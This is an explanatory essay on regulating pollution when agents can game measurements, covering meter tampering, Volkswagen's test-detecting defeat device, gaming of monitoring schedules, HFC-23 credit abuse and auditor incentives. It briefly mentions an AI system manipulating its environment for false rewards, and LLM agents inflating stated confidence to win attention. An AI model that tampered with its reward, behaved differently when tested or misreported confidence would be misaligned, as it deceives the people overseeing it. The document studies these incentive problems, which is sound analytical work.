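Ng and colleagues apply their protocol to a well-known thought experiment about an AI system that is told to make paperclips and turns every available resource into them. They argue that as production grew, other agents would lose more and more, while each additional paperclip would be worth less to the system. At some point, the other agents together would value stopping more than the system valued continuing, and the mechanism would stop production.

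They concede that this works only if the agents are in roughly equal positions. Suppose the maker values another day's production at 1,000 and ten others would lose 50 each. Production goes ahead, and the maker pays 500 to the regulator, not to the ten. If one agent's valuation always outweighs all the others combined, it can do whatever it wants under the mechanism. An agent can reach this position gradually if its early gains give it an advantage in later rounds. Ng and colleagues expect that preventing this would require additional controls, such as allocating some things partly by lottery.

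Differences in patience may have a similar effect. Ng and colleagues cite an impossibility result for agents that discount the future at different rates. If the system never chooses a plan that every agent would want to replace, the most patient agent becomes a dictator whose preferences determine the plan.

A regulator also needs some way to make agents submit valuations and pay. Ng and colleagues see no fundamental way to enforce this outside platforms built for the purpose, so the protocol would not work on powerful AI agents that operate elsewhere. Their paperclip argument assumes that other controls stop the paperclip maker from manipulating the environment to produce false rewards. If it could, the value it places on making more paperclips might never fall.

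## Measurements that the agent can influence

The tax that Dasgupta and colleagues propose gives each firm the same objective as society only if the meter measures the firm's emissions accurately. If a firm can lower its reading without cutting its emissions, its objective differs from society's.

Suppose firm 1 can hide f units from its meter at a cost of f², for instance by diluting samples. If it neither lied nor tampered, its total cost under this tax would be 53.25. Its best plan is to claim unpriced emissions of 9 instead of 12. The regulator then assigns 3 units to each firm. Firm 1 emits 6 and hides 3, so its meter shows the 3 units that the regulator expects. Its total cost falls to 42.75. The river receives 9 units instead of the planned 6, and social cost, including the 9 that firm 1 spends on tampering, rises from 73.5 to 85.5.

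Under the tax, if firm 1 could submit a whole cost curve, it would still do best to submit its true cost of lowering its reading. But the regulator needs to know the cost of lowering emissions, and a firm can have the same curve whether it lowers its reading at low cost by manipulating the measurement or by cutting emissions.

### How much a firm will hide

A plain tax of 7 makes the problem easier to see. Let hiding f units cost kf²/2, where a higher k means a meter that is harder to fool. The firm can't hide more than it emits, so f is at most x. Firm 1 minimizes

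(12 − x)²/2 + 7(x − f) + kf²/2.

As long as the meter reads above zero, the firm decides how much to emit separately from how much to hide. It still cuts its emissions to 5, and it hides units until the last one costs 7 to hide, the same as the tax on it, so the number hidden is f = 7/k. With k = 2, it hides 3.5 units at a total cost of 12.25 and pays tax on the other 1.5. The hiding doesn't make the river dirtier, but the regulator loses 24.5 in revenue, and half of that is wasted on hiding.

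Hiding emissions starts to harm the river once the firm can hide all of them, which happens when k falls to 1.4 and 7/k reaches 5. When k is below 1.4, an extra unit of emissions adds nothing to the firm's tax and costs only kx to hide. The firm therefore stops cleaning where 12 − x = kx, and emits x = 12/(1 + k).

| Meter | Emissions | Hidden | Reading | Spent on hiding | Tax | Firm 1's total cost |
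|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be fooled | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 59.5 |
| k = 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 12.25 | 10.5 | 47.25 |
| k = 1.4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 17.5 | 0 | 42 |
| k = 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| k = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

In the last row, if firm 2 is honest and emits its 2 units, damage is 72 instead of 24.5. But the regulator sees a reading of zero from firm 1 and may conclude that the tax has worked better than expected.

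If the price is t instead of 7, the firm hides t/k units and spends t²/(2k) hiding them, so doubling the price doubles the hidden quantity and quadruples the wasted spending. Once t reaches 12k/(1 + k), the meter reads zero and raising the price further changes nothing. With k = 0.2, this happens at a price of 2, so a tax of 7 protects the river no more than a tax of 2 would.

These results depend on how the tampering works. If it halves the meter reading, the firm in effect pays 3.5 per unit and emits 8.5 units. A device with a fixed cost can be worse. Suppose one costs 40 and hides all emissions. Without it, firm 1 bears tax and abatement costs of 12t − t²/2 at a price of t, which reach 40 when the price is 4. The firm emits about 8 units at a price just below 4, but if the price rises above 4, it buys the device and emits 12, so the higher price increases pollution in the river.

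### Reacting less to the reading

One response is to lower the price until tampering is no longer worthwhile. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study a contract between two parties in which one has an uncertain endowment and can misrepresent it at a cost. In the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify, the payment is fixed over a lower range of endowments, and above that range it rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of endowment.

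The same logic applies in the river example. Suppose hiding emissions costs a flat 5 per unit. At a price of 7, firm 1 emits 7 units, hides all of them and spends 35 on hiding. At a price just under 5, it also emits about 7 units but pays about 35 in tax, which the regulator can use. Lacker and Weinberg add that the best contract may still involve some falsification.

With the quadratic cost, the first hidden unit costs almost nothing, so every positive price leads to some tampering. Suppose only firm 1 can tamper, with k = 2, and both firms pay the same price. Social cost, the sum of damage, abatement and tampering costs, is lowest at a price of about 6.5. Lowering the price from 7 to that level reduces social cost only from 85.75 to 84.8.

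Waste is not the only cost of tampering. If the regulator knew that k was 2, it could add 3.5 units back to firm 1's reading and bill it for 5. It usually doesn't know, and then it can't tell a clean firm from a skilled cheat. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this loss of information. In their model, a person's reading is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is what the reading would be without manipulation, γ is the person's ability to game it, m is how easy it is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on it. The decision maker wants to match the decision to η.

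In their numerical example, η and γ vary by the same amount and are unrelated, and m is 1. The average squared error of the decision is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴,

once the decision maker has corrected for the average amount of gaming. The first term is the error from reacting too little to real differences, and the second is the error that gaming adds. Someone who learned from data that nobody had yet gamed would choose β = 1. The error would be 1, no better than ignoring the reading altogether. If they kept re-estimating as people responded, they would settle at 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. The best choice is to commit to 0.59, which lowers the error to about 0.29.

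A small reduction from 0.68 barely lowers accuracy, because 0.68 is already the best use of the data people produce in response to it. But the reduction makes people game less, so the data improve. The commitment is hard to keep. Once people have adjusted to 0.59, 0.74 would be the best use of the new data, and the decision maker will be tempted to switch to it. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit data like this would lose out to its competitors. A regulator has no competitors, but its successors may not feel bound by its promise.

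### A standard that allows for cheating

Some readings determine whether a product is approved rather than how much someone pays. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses vehicle emissions tests as its main example. Suppose the legal limit is 10 units, and hiding each unit costs the manufacturer a quarter of what approval is worth. If the test standard is also 10, the manufacturer gains by cheating on any car that emits between 10 and 14 units.

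The regulator can instead require a test result of 6. The manufacturer of a car that emits slightly more than 10 would then need to hide more than 4 units, which costs more than approval is worth. The manufacturer of a car that emits 9 can still get it approved by hiding 3. Every car within the legal limit gets approved and no other car does, even though many of the results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that the best test must lead to it.

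The burden falls on manufacturers that comply with the law. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) notes, in describing this result, that even a qualified agent has to exert effort to pass. Under the optimal rule, a manufacturer whose car emits 9 and who does not cheat gets approval only a quarter of the time. An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* reports that the agent is better off under the best falsification-proof test. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise favours falsification-proof rules because they put no such burden on agents.

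A stricter standard also has limits. Suppose hiding a unit of emissions costs only an eighth of the value of approval, and no car can emit less than 6. A manufacturer could then get a car that emits 11 through the test by hiding five units, at a cost of five eighths of that value. To remove the incentive to cheat, the regulator would have to approve such a car three times in eight when the manufacturer didn't cheat. If cheating costs nothing, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the test is useless unless the regulator can detect tampering.

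Repeated testing has a related limit. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal who can keep an agent on probation and test him at every moment, but can't commit to what she will do later. To keep a bad agent from faking good results, she has to limit how intensively she tests. She either decides correctly after a delay that reduces her payoff or decides at once and risks a mistake.

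### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device" in about 482,000 diesel cars. This software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road, where the EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

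This resembles the example of the device with a fixed cost. Once engineers have written the software, copying it into another car costs almost nothing, and it hides a large excess as easily as a small one. A stricter laboratory standard would have achieved little, because the software could have made the cars meet that standard in the laboratory too.

Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and both passed in the laboratory. On the road, one exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the standard on the road as well.

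Regulators can defend against this by measuring cars in real use. If the software can't distinguish a measured trip from any other, a manufacturer can pass only by making the car clean on every trip. Since 2017 the European Union has required road tests of new models with portable instruments, at first allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. But these tests are scheduled, the manufacturer knows which speeds and temperatures count, and software might detect those conditions. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars are harder to anticipate, but each reading lasts only a moment, so a regulator needs many readings to judge a model.

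### One day in six

An agent can exploit a meter that covers only part of the harm without tampering with it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent divides its effort between several tasks, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. It can then be better to weaken the rewards or drop them.

Suppose a plant's maintenance crew has 10 hours a week. An hour spent on the filters prevents one unit of metered discharge, and an hour spent on the pipes prevents two units of unmetered seepage, which does the same harm per unit. The owner loses product through the leaks, so without a charge the crew spends 5 hours on each task. If a charge on the metered discharge moves all 10 hours to the filters, discharge falls by 5 units and seepage rises by 10, so total harm increases by 5 units' worth even though the meter is accurate.

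Similarly, regulators may measure pollution only at certain times. Many US sites that monitor particulate air pollution take a sample only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such sites. Particle levels were about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% in months after a county's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and almost zero when pollution was far below the standard.

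Natural causes are unlikely to produce a six-day cycle, and Zou checked several places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants with no regulatory standard. A gap of about 2.1% at 490 sites disappeared after they closed. Most of the change came from higher pollution on the former monitoring days, which suggests that someone had been suppressing pollution on those days rather than just moving it to other days.

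Local governments may have coordinated some of this, since the EPA penalises whole counties for bad air. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on monitoring days than on other days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and so can shift production between days.

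Randomising the schedule would remove the opportunity without requiring more measurements. Suppose the regulator meters firm 1 on one day in six and charges 42 for each unit emitted that day, to cover all six days. If the firm knows the date, it emits nothing on that day and 12 units on each of the others, an average of 10. If the regulator picks the day at random, each unit costs the firm 7 on average, and it emits 5 every day. This assumes that the firm doesn't learn the date before choosing its emissions and cares only about the average bill.

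Keeping the date secret may be the hard part, because Zou notes that filter-based sampling requires field crews and laboratory work. Local officials therefore need some notice, and they may be the ones coordinating the response. An alternative is to sample more often. Zou found no significant gap at sites that sampled every third day, although some showed signs of gaming. According to 1993 EPA figures cited by Zou, daily sampling cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day.

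A local government can also turn the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021; journal version 2026) tested whether monitors stopped recording when local governments had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, it found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. The paper considers estimating the missing readings and using remote sensing as remedies. If the regulator fills each gap with an estimate, turning off a monitor no longer removes a bad day from the record.

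Outside operators help only if the agent can't influence them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs related contracts with the company assigned to run its monitoring stations.

### Paid to destroy a gas

A regulator can measure a quantity correctly and still pay the wrong amount if the agent controls the baseline. Suppose a firm is paid p(B − x) for reducing emissions, where p is the price per unit, B is the baseline and x is the firm's actual emissions. If B is fixed, the payment gives the firm the same incentive to cut emissions as a tax of p per unit. If the firm can influence B, it also earns p for every unit it adds to B.

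Duggan and Roberts's rebate gives a firm a reason to pollute more before regulation begins. It pays firm 1, at a price of 7, for every unit below its emissions before regulation. If the firm knows this is coming, it can emit 19 units into the river in the baseline year instead of 12. If the extra 7 units cost the firm 7²/2 = 24.5, the higher baseline then adds 7 × 7 = 49 a year to its rebate for as long as that baseline applies.

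The best-known case involves HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The United Nations counted a ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let industrialised countries meet their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing ones, factories earned credits for destroying the gas. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits peaked at over €24 in 2008. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, these projects had received 52% of all credits issued by mid-2010, and the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

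A factory that made more waste could earn more credits by destroying it. At a waste rate of 3%, making 100 tons of refrigerant produces 3 tons of HFC-23, and destroying that earns 35,100 credits. At a rate of 1.1%, the same output earns 12,870 credits. The UN tried to limit this by capping both the waste rate and the refrigerant output that could earn credits. The cap on the waste rate was 3% or the factory's lowest annual rate from 2000 to 2004, whichever was lower.

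Plants seem to have treated the caps as targets. The CDM Methodologies Panel found that twelve stopped production when they reached the output cap, and that one had managed a waste rate of 1.1% over five months. *AM0001 Revision request* (2010), a submission by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, pointed out that most plants ran just above the cut-off waste rate, and that two of them had run well below it in periods when they couldn't earn credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when it earned no credits. Waste rates also vary with a plant's load and the age of its catalyst, but these are unlikely to have followed the crediting rules by chance.

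Russian factories that earned credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries, show what can happen without the caps. SEI's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds* reports that the operators of three plants removed the safeguards in 2011 and increased production of the waste gases to unprecedented levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste sulphur hexafluoride at one plant rose from 2% to 16.9% of the useful output of that gas. Schneider estimated that Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) counts 54 million credits for all four projects of this type, so more than half may have been unearned.

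The factories did destroy the extra gas. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the harm came from countries that bought the credits and used them instead of cutting their own emissions.

Some evidence suggests that the CDM's overall total was less distorted. Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that some factories had increased refrigerant production during the baseline years and received too many credits, while others received too few. These errors may have cancelled out in the total, but each factory would still have had an incentive to raise its baseline production.

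A charge on the level of emissions needs no baseline. If a factory had to pay for each ton of HFC-23 it released, making an extra ton and burning it would only add to its costs. But someone has to compel the factory to pay, and the developing countries in the CDM had no binding emission targets. Credits gave factories a reason to join voluntarily, which a tax could not have done.

If the regulator has to pay for reductions, it can at least use a baseline the factory doesn't control. In *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel considered crediting all eligible production lines at a fixed waste rate of 1.0%. By then the CDM's board had suspended the old method, and Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011) reports that the European Union had decided to ban the credits from its market from 2013.

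A fixed rate removes the reward for a wasteful process but not for making more refrigerant, since each ton would still earn up to 117 credits. The panel had warned that a lower rate might not be enough if demand for refrigerant fell below the factories' combined output caps. A baseline fixed in tons would also remove the reward for extra output, but it would pay a factory for closing even if it had already planned to close.

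### Charging for the fuel

Sometimes a regulator can avoid measuring emissions by charging for an input. Burning a kilogram of carbon completely produces about 3.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any engine, so a tax on the carbon in fuel is nearly a tax on carbon dioxide emissions. Software in the car can't change how much carbon the driver bought. The regulator can collect the tax from a few refineries and importers instead of millions of drivers, although it still has to watch for smuggling and for untaxed heating oil sold as motor fuel.

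An input charge doesn't reward anyone for cleaning up after the input has been used. Suppose firm 1 can cut its discharge by a units by using less of a chemical, at a cost of a², and by b units by filtering, at a cost of b². Under an emissions tax of 7 per unit, it cuts 3.5 units each way and emits the familiar 5. Under an equivalent charge on the chemical, it still cuts 3.5 units by using less of it, but has no reason to filter, so it emits 8.5.

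Whether the input charge does worse than a tax on meter readings depends on how easily the firm can fool the meter. If firm 2 emits its 2 units in every case, social cost is about 91.9 with the input charge. With the tax on readings, it is 85.75 if k = 2 and 108.5 if k = 0.2. A regulator should therefore keep the meter if it is fairly secure, and charge for the chemical instead if the meter is very easy to fool.

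Some harms depend little on the amount of any input. Nitrogen oxides depend mainly on how an engine burns its fuel and treats its exhaust, so a carbon tax would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. It could make the problem worse, since some adjustments that save fuel increase nitrogen oxides. A tax on the ingredients of refrigerant would likewise give a factory little reason to destroy its HFC-23.

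A refund can restore the reward for cleaning up. A power plant that captures carbon dioxide and stores it underground could reclaim the tax on that carbon. But the regulator would have to measure how much the plant had stored, and the plant would gain by overstating it. The refund also has to stay below the tax plus the cost of fuel and capture. If it were higher, the plant could profit by burning fuel just to capture the carbon, much as the factories profited by making HFC-23 just to destroy it.

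## Audits, penalties and the incentives of auditors

A regulator that can't stop firms from misstating their emissions can check some of the statements and punish the false ones. Let q be the probability that a lie comes to light, G the gain from lying, and P everything a firm loses if it is caught, including the tax it tried to avoid. A firm that cares only about its average payoff will be honest if

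qP ≥ G.

Suppose the river regulator has no meter and taxes each firm on the emissions it reports. At a tax of 7 per unit, an honest firm 1 emits 5 units and owes 35. Reporting zero would save it 35, so if the regulator audits one report in ten, the penalty has to be at least 350 to deter this. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) solves the same kind of condition for the smallest audit probability that deters a lie.

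A flat penalty of 350 would still fail. A firm that plans to report zero has no reason to limit its emissions, so it would emit 12 units and also save its abatement cost of 24.5. Its total gain would be 59.5, so the flat penalty would have to be 595 to offset it. A penalty of 70 for each hidden unit works better. Hiding a unit then costs the firm 7 on average, the same as declaring it, so the firm emits 5 units whether or not it reports them truthfully.

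### What a firm can lose

Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that catching offenders uses up resources, while a fine only transfers money. The cheapest approach is therefore to combine rare checks with heavy fines. An audit rate of one in a thousand would deter firm 1 from hiding its 5 units if the penalty were 35,000.

But firm 1 may not have 35,000. If it can pay only 200, the audit rate must be at least 35/200, or 17.5%, and 29.75% if the firm would also stop cleaning. Audits at rate q can't deter misreporting that gains a firm more than q times its wealth. If the gain exceeds the firm's wealth, even certain detection won't deter it.

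Steven Shavell analysed the same limit for accidents in 1986, calling it the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm worth 200 runs a plant with a 5% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of damage. A valve costing 20 would prevent the accident, avoiding an expected damage of 50. But the firm can lose at most 200, however large the fine, so its own expected loss without the valve is only 10 and it does not buy one.

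Inspecting the plant before any accident works better. The firm saves 20 by leaving out the valve, so a penalty of 200 for a missing valve is enough if the chance of inspection is one in ten. The regulator can also require a bond in advance, as Chandra and colleagues propose, or insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to check for the valve. Either requirement may exclude small firms that would have been careful.

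Some penalties don't depend on wealth. *Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth* (Caffera and Dubra, 2007) reports that in Uruguay, a person who files a false declaration about a plant's abatement technology can go to prison, and the authorities can close the plant temporarily. Where fines are impossible, the regulator may have few other ways to punish misreporting. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) notes that an agent audited after using a resource keeps the benefit, which limits the punishment.

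Rare audits also make payments more erratic. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform where several AI programs each state how likely their contribution is to be relevant, and the platform gives its limited attention to the most confident. When selection was the only reward, the programs raised their stated confidence by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the proposed remedy, the platform checks a random share of contributions and divides the audited part of each payment by the audit probability. At an audit rate of 1%, this part is a hundred times larger than it would be if the platform checked everything. The average incentive stays the same, but the variance of the payments grows in inverse proportion to the audit rate. The proof of honesty assumes that the programs are risk-neutral, which a small firm probably wouldn't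 be.

### Which reports to check

The simplest policy is to check every suspicious report. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces the study of such policies to Robert Townsend's 1979 work on lenders who must pay to verify what a borrower earned. If the lender either always or never checks a given report, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender checks only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The sum has to be fixed because a borrower who could choose among several unchecked reports would always choose the one with the smallest payment.

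Suppose a plant's emissions vary between 0 and 10 units with the quality of its raw material, and the price is 7 per unit. The regulator could charge a flat 49 and audit any plant that claims to have emitted less than 7 units. No plant would gain by lying, but one that had already emitted 7 units could emit three more at no extra charge. A flat charge of 70 would put a price on every unit, but the regulator would then have to audit every plant that claimed less than 10 units.

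Random checks are much cheaper. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that the best audits are random when the regulator can commit to the odds in advance. Kim Border and Joel Sobel found in 1987 that, to deter people from understating their wealth, an auditor should check low reports more often than high ones. If the plant can pay at most 200, reporting r units can save it at most 7(10 − r), so an audit rate of 7(10 − r)/200 is enough to deter underreporting. The regulator then audits 35% of reports of zero, 17.5% of reports of 5 and no reports of 10. If all levels of emissions are equally likely, it audits 17.5% of reports on average, and the plant still pays 7 for every unit.

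Mookherjee and Png also found that the regulator should reward agents whose reports turn out to be true. In the earlier example, where firm 1 could pay only 200 and kept emitting 5 units, a reward of 50 after a clean audit would leave the firm 250 better off if an audit confirmed its report than if it exposed a lie. The necessary audit rate would fall from 17.5% to 14%.

The hard part is to keep auditing. If the policy works, every report is true and the audits find no violations, so a regulator short of money will be tempted to stop. Firms that expect this will start to lie. A law that fixes the number of audits may help, and so may a budget that the agency can spend only on audits.

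Audits can also keep harmful agents out altogether. *Audited Auctions* (2026) considers harmful advertising, with audits that take place after the auction and don't change how it selects the winners. But an advertiser must consider the cost of an audit when deciding whether to take part, and that cost depends on the harm its advertisements do. In the version that audits participants, those who still join have the usual reason to bid honestly.

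### A lower price for confession

Suppose a plant sometimes has a spill that does 35 of damage, and inspectors discover one spill in ten. A penalty of 350 makes the plant pay an average of 35 per spill, which equals the damage. In 1994 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed letting the plant report the spill itself and pay 35, or slightly less. The plant still has the same incentive to avoid spills, but the regulator no longer has to investigate plants that report. If 40 of 100 plants report a spill, the regulator can inspect one in ten of the remaining 60, which takes six inspections instead of ten. Plants that report also pay a known amount instead of risking the larger penalty.

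A tax on reported emissions with random audits works in the same way, since each honest report is a confession at 7 per unit.

A plant will report its own spills only if the price of a reported spill is no higher than the expected penalty for hiding one. If the plant can pay at most 200 and inspectors find one spill in ten, hiding a spill costs it 20 on average, so it won't report one at a price of 35. If the regulator lowers the price to 20, the plant will report every spill, but it won't spend 30 to prevent one because a spill costs it only 20. Self-reporting saves on inspections, but it doesn't make up for a penalty that is too small.

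### Firms that undercut each other's lies

Caffera and Dubra claim that a regulator can get honest cost reports with an arbitrarily small fine and an arbitrarily small chance of discovering a lie. Their main requirement is that every firm has at least one twin, a firm with the same abatement costs. The regulator sets emission limits instead of a tax, so firms want to overstate their costs. It asks each firm for its cost function and then takes three steps:

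1. In each industry, it imposes on every firm the strictest limit that any firm's report implies.
2. It inspects one firm. If the reports differ, it usually picks a firm whose report implies the loosest limit. With n firms in the industry, the probability of this must be greater than (n − 1)/n.
3. The inspection reveals a lie with some small probability, and the liar pays a fine.

Suppose firms 1 and 2 would each emit 12 units without regulation. The efficient limit is 4 units each, at an abatement cost of 32 per firm. If both claim 18, the limit rises to 6 and each firm's cost falls to 18. If firm 1 instead claims 17.99, the limit tightens by about 0.003 units, which costs firm 1 about 0.02. But if the inspector visits the higher claimant nine times in ten, firm 1's chance of a visit falls from 50% to 10%. With a fine of 10 and a 1% chance that a visit exposes the lie, this saves firm 1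 an expected 0.04, more than the tighter limit costs it.

Firm 2 then has the same reason to undercut firm 1, much as two shops selling identical goods undercut each other's prices. They stop only when they report the truth. Once one firm is honest, its report sets the limit, and the other gains nothing by exaggerating. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium. Caffera and Dubra consider this an improvement on the schemes of Kwerel and of Dasgupta and colleagues, which may have other equilibria.

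The proof is valid for a single round, but the example suggests that the result is fragile over many rounds. Firm 1 gains 0.02 by undercutting but risks losing the 14 that the shared lie saves it every year. Two firms that meet repeatedly would hardly need a formal agreement to avoid undercutting each other's claims. Caffera and Dubra concede that firms could collude in a repeated game. They think a regulator that strongly suspects collusion, for instance because there are few firms, may do best to estimate the costs itself.

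The fine can be tiny only if firms can undercut by tiny amounts. Real firms don't know their costs to the second decimal place, and Caffera and Dubra suggest letting them choose from a menu of cost functions, which they note would have to be fairly large for small fines to be enough. If firms 1 and 2 had to claim whole numbers, firm 1 would lose about 2.06 by lowering its claim from 18 to 17. The fine would have to be more than 500 to make that worthwhile at the same odds of inspection and discovery.

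They defend the assumption of twins by comparing processes instead of whole firms. A maker of leather shoes and a maker of leather car seats both tan hides, and the EPA studies costs process by process. If the firms aren't quite alike, the loss may be modest. With the original figures of 12 and 9, honest reports would give both firms the 3-unit limit that suits firm 2, raising social cost from 73.5 to 76.5. A firm with no twin could claim whatever cost left it unregulated and risk only the tiny fine, so the regulator has to rely on its own estimates for such firms.

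The inspector in this scheme checks statements about costs. Caffera and Dubra set aside the separate problem of measuring whether firms keep to their limits.

### Making the agent prove its innocence

A regulator can also charge every firm a default amount unless the firm proves that it did less harm. Steve Cicala, David Hémous and Morten Olsen proposed a version of this in 2022 for cases where the regulator knows total emissions but not who caused them. Each firm either proves its emissions and pays tax on them, or pays a tax on its output based on the average emissions of the firms that haven't disclosed theirs.

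Suppose ten plants of equal size emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, the tax is 7 per unit, and proving emissions costs 6. Plants without proof are taxed on their group's average, which starts at 5.5, so each would owe 38.5. The four cleanest plants save money by proving their emissions. That raises the average of the rest to 7.5, which makes proof worthwhile for the next two. The average then rises to 8.5 and to 9, and one more plant opts out each time. Only the two dirtiest plants remain, and each pays for 9.5 units. The other eight now save 7 for every unit they cut. The last two save nothing by cutting on their own, because their bill depends on their output and the group's average.

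The regulator could skip these rounds by using a pessimistic default. If it charged for 10 units from the start, nine plants would provide proof immediately, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the average. But a clean plant that couldn't afford the proof would be heavily overcharged. The nine proofs would also cost 54 in total, which is wasteful if the plants have few cheap ways to cut emissions.

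The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism also uses defaults. Its charges apply to imports of steel, cement and some other goods from January 2026, and an importer can declare either the verified emissions of the foreign plant or a default value. Under rules the European Commission adopted in December 2025, the default for most goods is the exporting country's average emissions per ton of product plus a mark-up. The mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, but only 1% for fertilisers. If there are no reliable data for a country, the default comes from the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per ton.

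Where country data exist, this default is not very pessimistic. If a country's steel mills emit an average of 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, the default is 2.2 tons in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. A mill that emits 1.5 tons has good reason to prove it, but one that emits 3 will prefer the default, and its importer will pay for 0.8 tons too few per ton of steel in 2026 and 0.4 too few from 2028. Because the average covers all of the country's producers, the default doesn't rise automatically when cleaner mills opt out, whereas it would in Cicala, Hémous and Olsen's scheme.

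Reversing the burden of proof changes who must produce the evidence but doesn't remove the motive to fake it. In the example with ten plants, the dirtiest would save 63 in tax by proving that it emitted 1 unit instead of 10. The reliability of the proof then depends heavily on the person who signs it, who often works for the firm.

### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. In theory, an auditor that filed false readings could lose its licence, but the regulator considered the reports useless and barely looked at them. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

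The condition qP ≥ G explains this behaviour when applied to the auditor, who risked almost nothing by being dishonest but could lose the client by being honest.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
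- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants for a fee repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

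In the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulate air pollution were above the legal limit. When the readings were repeated, 59% were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% were in that range when the readings were repeated. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

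The new rules lowered the rate of false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end it. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeated readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the trial had simply attracted more honest people.

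The plants also became cleaner. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because honest audits exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, which it reserves for readings far above the limit.

Even at a recheck rate of 20%, a team that falsifies many reports will probably have at least one rechecked. A team may audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified readings at all 15 and each plant had a one-in-five chance of a recheck, it would escape every recheck only about 3.5% of the time. Its accuracy score also affected its pay for all its audits, so a few readings that didn't match the rechecks could cost it far more than the fee for one plant.

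The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and rechecks would achieve little if plants could hire the most lenient auditor. Plants in both groups also knew the audit dates, so some may have run their filters harder on those days. The unannounced rechecks would catch this only if the plant had already gone back to running its filters less.

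### Meters in place of visits

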